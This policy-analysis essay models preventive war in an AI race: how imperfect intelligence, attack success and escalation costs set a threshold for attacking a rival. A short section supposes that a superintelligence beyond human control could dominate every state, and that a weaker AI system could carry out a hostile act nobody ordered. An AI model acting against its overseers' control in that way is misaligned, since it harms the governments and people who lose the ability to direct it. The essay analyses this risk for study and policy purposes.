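*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) is the best starting point for modelling how one state observes another's progress. In the model, one state can invest in a nuclear programme, which advances by chance, and another state discovers each advance by chance. Without a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Depending on luck, the result can be a surprise bomb, a crisis over a suspected one, or a war against a programme that was not close to success.

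This model covers two of the table's columns, changing and hidden capability, along with the option to attack. To fit AI, it would need two states that each develop the technology and watch the other. It would also need a less definite endpoint, because a decisive lead in AI might be harder to recognize than a nuclear test.

A fuller model could represent a government's beliefs about its rival's aims as probabilities over types, such as a state that only wants security and one that wants to dominate. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals are compatible with its own. In this model, the declining state benefits from limited containment, meaning competition short of war. Containment reduces an ambitious rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence is good enough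 to prevent war even when the power shift is large, and preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own.

That result supports a more favourable view of measures like American chip controls, which count as provocations in the spiral model. But it depends on friendly states staying friendly, even after a change of leader. Good intentions also give little protection against an accident, so a friendly but reckless rival could be as frightening as a hostile one. A model of AI competition would therefore need types of state that differ in how careful they are as well as in what they want.

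### Kinds of attack and other actors

Most models with an option to attack offer only one kind of attack. A fuller model would represent the separate steps of an escalation ladder, each with its own chance of success and risk of escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder whose steps include corrupting a rival's AI models and destroying chip supply chains. Past sabotage could supply rough estimates for the milder steps. The paper's examples include Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyber operations against North Korea's programme.

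The model should also let a state choose again after seeing the result of its first action. A failed cyberattack would leave the rival's programme intact, warn the rival, and perhaps leave less time for another attempt.

Private companies build most advanced AI, but in the RAND model, governments direct them. A fuller model would give companies their own payoffs, such as revenue, and let each government see only part of what its own companies are doing. A rival might then mistake a company's unexpected breakthrough for a government plan. The model would also allow for a company acting against everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions an earlier proposal that some actor, possibly a private one, should use advanced AI to disable the world's AI chips before anyone loses control of a superintelligence. Both Washington and Beijing would presumably treat that as an attack.

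The risk that someone starts a confrontation by mistake rises with the number of actors. If five governments or companies each had a 5 percent chance per year of making such a mistake, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 23 percent.

Wars between smaller states matter too, even if no great power joins them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) estimates their indirect effect by multiplying three terms: how much a smaller war adds to instability, how often great powers have crises, and how often those crises become wars. If great powers have a crisis in 4 percent of years and 10 percent of crises become wars, the yearly risk of war is 0.4 percent. One smaller war that raises this risk by a fifth brings it to only 0.48 percent, but five such wars, each raising it by a further fifth, would bring it to about 1 percent.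 The paper concludes that reducing this danger may require arms control and better management of alliances, because settling any single conflict would remove only a little of it.

### AI that its owner may not control

Models of the AI race usually represent loss of control as a harm to both countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence beyond human control might dominate every state. It would then be another player, with aims that neither government had chosen. Even a much weaker system could carry out a hostile act that nobody ordered, so a fuller model needs to include some probability that no government is behind an attack.

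The threat of attack could also make an AI system less safe, even if a rival made the threat partly to prevent a dangerous system. The race models leave out this connection. With a learning rate of 0.5 per year, Tan's formula for the effect of safety research over time gives a 39 percent chance of a safe system after one year and a 78 percent chance after three. A developer that expected an attack in the second year would therefore have a reason to deploy after one year instead of three.

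### An illustration: when an alarm leads to an attack

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to combine three of these parts: imperfect observation, an attack that may fail, and the risk of escalation. A state believes with probability *q* that its rival is near a decisive lead. An attack would stop the rival with probability *s*, the state would lose *L* if the rival succeeded, and the expected cost of escalation is *E*. The state attacks if

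*q* × *s* × *L* > *E*.

With *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *E* = 20, it attacks when *q* is above 0.4.

Before it receives any intelligence, the state believes there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is near a decisive lead. This is its prior. Its intelligence service raises an alarm in 90 percent of cases where the rival is near such a lead and in 20 percent of cases where it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near a decisive lead in 100, which would produce 90 correct alarms, and the other 900 would produce 180 false ones. Only a third of the alarms would be correct, so the state does not attack.

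| | Prior | False alarm rate | Belief after an alarm | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 20% | 33% | No |
| Better intelligence | 10% | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| Faster AI progress | 20% | 20% | 53% | Yes |

Better intelligence can therefore make an alarm more dangerous, because the state now trusts alarms enough to act on them, whereas it used to ignore them because most were false. With the better intelligence, it would attack in 180 of 1,000 situations, and half of those attacks would hit a rival that was not near a decisive lead.

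Still better intelligence would reverse much of this. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the state would attack 99 times, and only 9 of the attacks would be mistaken. The worst false alarm rate is just under 15 percent, where an alarm is barely convincing enough to prompt an attack. The state would then attack about 225 times, and about three in five attacks would be mistakes. If monitoring improves slowly, the false alarm rate could stay in this range for years.

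Faster progress has a similar effect even if the intelligence service does not change. If a government comes to think a breakthrough is more likely, it could go to war over a report it would have dismissed a year earlier.

A larger feared loss lowers the threshold. Suppose the state also thinks that a rival close to a decisive lead has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case the state would lose 300 instead of 100. The average loss rises to 140 and the threshold falls to 29 percent, so even the starting case's alarm leads to an attack. A greater shared danger can give both countries a reason to slow down in the race models, but in this example it gives one of them a reason to attack the other. A fuller model would have to include both effects, and which was stronger would depend partly on whether the rival also feared losing control.

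*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could lower the feared loss by credibly committing not to abuse a decisive advantage. If such a commitment reduced *L* to 60, the threshold would rise to 67 percent and none of the alarms in the table would lead to an attack. A state already 90 percent sure would still attack. This fits the paper's conclusion that restraint would work best if adversaries were worried but uncertain, and would be much harder to make convincing if they were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them.

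A fuller model would have to include milder kinds of attack, because having one available can make an attack of some kind more likely but a missile strike less likely. Suppose the attack in the example is a missile strike, and the state could instead launch a cyberattack with a 20 percent chance of success and an expected escalation cost of 5. The state would now act at a belief of 25 percent instead of 40, but would not prefer missiles until its belief exceeded 50 percent.

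*Against racing to AGI* is therefore partly right to warn about projects that resist sabotage. If the rival made its data centres immune to cyberattack, a state that was 45 percent sure would switch from a cyberattack to missiles, but one that was 30 percent sure would switch to doing nothing.

### If the rival foresees the attack

So far the rival has not reacted to the threat of attack. Suppose instead that it chooses whether to try for a decisive lead, and that it knows how reliable the other side's intelligence is. An attempt is worth 24 to the rival, and it loses 60 if attacked, whether or not it was making an attempt.

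Neither side can then always do the same thing. If the state attacked after every alarm, the rival would never make an attempt. But then every alarm would be false, so the state would have no reason to attack, and the rival could safely try again. In equilibrium, the rival makes an attempt just often enough that, after an alarm, the state believes there is exactly a 40 percent chance that an attempt is under way. The state attacks after just enough alarms to make an attempt barely worthwhile.

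| | False alarm rate 20% | False alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival makes an attempt | 13% | 7% |
| Chance that an alarm leads to an attack | 57% | 50% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 17% | 8% |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | 60% | 60% |

When the rival can respond, better intelligence roughly halves both the attempts and the attacks, the opposite of its effect when the rival could not. But the improvement deters the rival only if the rival knows about it. A government that secretly improved its monitoring would begin to act on alarms without making its rival more cautious, as in the earlier case.

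As the alarms improve, the rival makes fewer attempts, so the share of attacks that are mistaken does not fall. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that when threats are effective, most of the remaining suspects are innocent. A rival with no plan to dominate would therefore have good reason to help the other side avoid false alarms.

A rival that did want to dominate could hide its work. If it cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent, with the prior and the false alarm rate both at 10 percent, an alarm would leave the state only 36 percent sure, and the state would not attack. The rival could also protect its data centres. If an attack had only a 30 percent chance of success, the state would have to be more than 67 percent sure before it attacked.

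Bas and Coe find that better monitoring may even encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains why. An observer with good intelligence is more likely to catch a programme close to success, but also more likely to recognise one that has made little progress. The observer may relax in the second case, giving the programme a chance to advance unnoticed.

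The two results differ because the observer in Bas and Coe's model can wait, so early work on a bomb is fairly safe. In the example here, the state gets one alarm and makes one decision. AI could resemble either case. If the path to a decisive lead takes years and has visible stages, waiting makes sense and better monitoring may encourage a rival to start. If an intelligence explosion could take a few months, an observer that waited might not get another chance to act.

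### Which numbers exist

The example's threshold depends only on *E* divided by *s* times *L*, so calculating it requires only the ratio of the loss from escalation to the feared loss, and the chance that an attack works. But the plausible range of thresholds is very wide. If the loss from escalation is a tenth of the feared loss and an attack has a 70 percent chance of working, the threshold is 14 percent. If the ratio is four tenths and the chance of success is 30 percent, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the state would not attack even if it were certain.

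Other models have the same difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help enforce agreements, models when two states would keep an agreement not to race. It assumes that winning a race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating and that racing brings at least a 10 percent chance of doom. The agreement is then stable if a state that broke it would have less than a 74 percent chance of winning (1 divided by 1.5 × 0.9). According to the paper, winning could be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. By the same calculation, the threshold would be 56 percent if winning were worth twice as much and 11 percent if it were worth 10 times as much. Whether the agreement looks stable therefore depends largely on a guess about how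 much governments want to expand.

Historical data give better estimates for some other parts. Chicago Policy Review reports that Bas and Coe tested their theory on a dataset of 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent when success was further off. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. These percentages imply at most about 13 attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The 6 percent figure is less useful for AI than the pattern that danger rises as a programme seems to approach success, because nearly all the targets lacked nuclear weapons. The non-great-power study also takes the rates of great-power crises and of their escalation from existing research, and estimates only the effect of smaller wars.

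Surveys give some idea of how likely a breakthrough is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Estimated timelines have shortened since then. These surveys cover researchers, but a model of a crisis needs the beliefs of presidents and generals, who may have thought about the question much less or heard about it mainly from companies that sell AI.

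Crisis exercises could give a rough estimate of the threshold, at least for Americans who know the crisis is simulated. The organisers of RAND's Day After AGI series could tell randomly chosen groups that intelligence agencies put the chance of a Chinese breakthrough at 20, 40 or 60 percent, and record which kinds of attack each group recommended.

### Small models and large simulations

Abraham and colleagues argue for using only a few parameters, though a simulation could be built to include all the missing parts. They say a simple model gives policymakers with different views a common starting point and helps them separate risks that come from the technology from risks that come from the countries' incentives, which cooperation might change.

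A fuller model would also be hard to calibrate. Low, medium and high settings for each of the seven missing parts would give 2,187 combinations, and there is no record of AI crises from which to judge which is realistic. Somebody who wanted the simulation to favour an attack could probably find settings that produced that result. The threshold example is simple enough that a reader who disagrees with the result can find the number responsible in a minute.

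Simulations with language models need no explicit payoffs, but their assumptions are hidden inside the models, as the differences between the models in Payne's games suggest.

Small models leave out some important interactions. Better intelligence raised the risk of attack when the rival was passive and lowered it when the rival could respond, so a model with only one of these versions would have led to misleading advice. A reasonable approach is to add one part at a time and keep it only if it changes the result. Tan's random process for the value of AGI would not change it, as Tan more or less acknowledges. Hidden progress and the rival's response would, but only if the modeller included them together.

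### Testing a model without cases

The most serious objection to a fuller model is that nobody can test a model of a crisis that has never happened, so added complexity might only make guesses look scientific. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence even on AI in nuclear forces.

The objection is largely correct for forecasts of how likely a war is. Suppose one model puts the chance of a preventive attack at 1 percent per year and another puts it at 5 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 90 percent under the first model and 60 percent under the second, so a decade without one would barely help anyone choose between them.

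The separate parts of a model would be easier to test than the whole. Bas and Coe tested their account of imperfect observation on nuclear programmes, and researchers could check whether intelligence agencies' past alarms were right as often as a model assumes. They could also test a model's predictions about events short of an attack. If rising capability makes preventive attacks more tempting, we would expect governments to start planning them, spy more intensively and disperse their data centres well before anyone attacks. Much of the evidence would be secret, though, and there are also commercial reasons to disperse data centres.

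Models can also expose mistakes in an argument even when there are no cases to study. The threshold example refutes the claim that better intelligence always makes a crisis safer, though it cannot be used to reliably estimate how likely a war is. To defend that claim, its supporters would have to specify what the rival knows, how it would respond and how quickly. Analysts can investigate those questions before a crisis begins.
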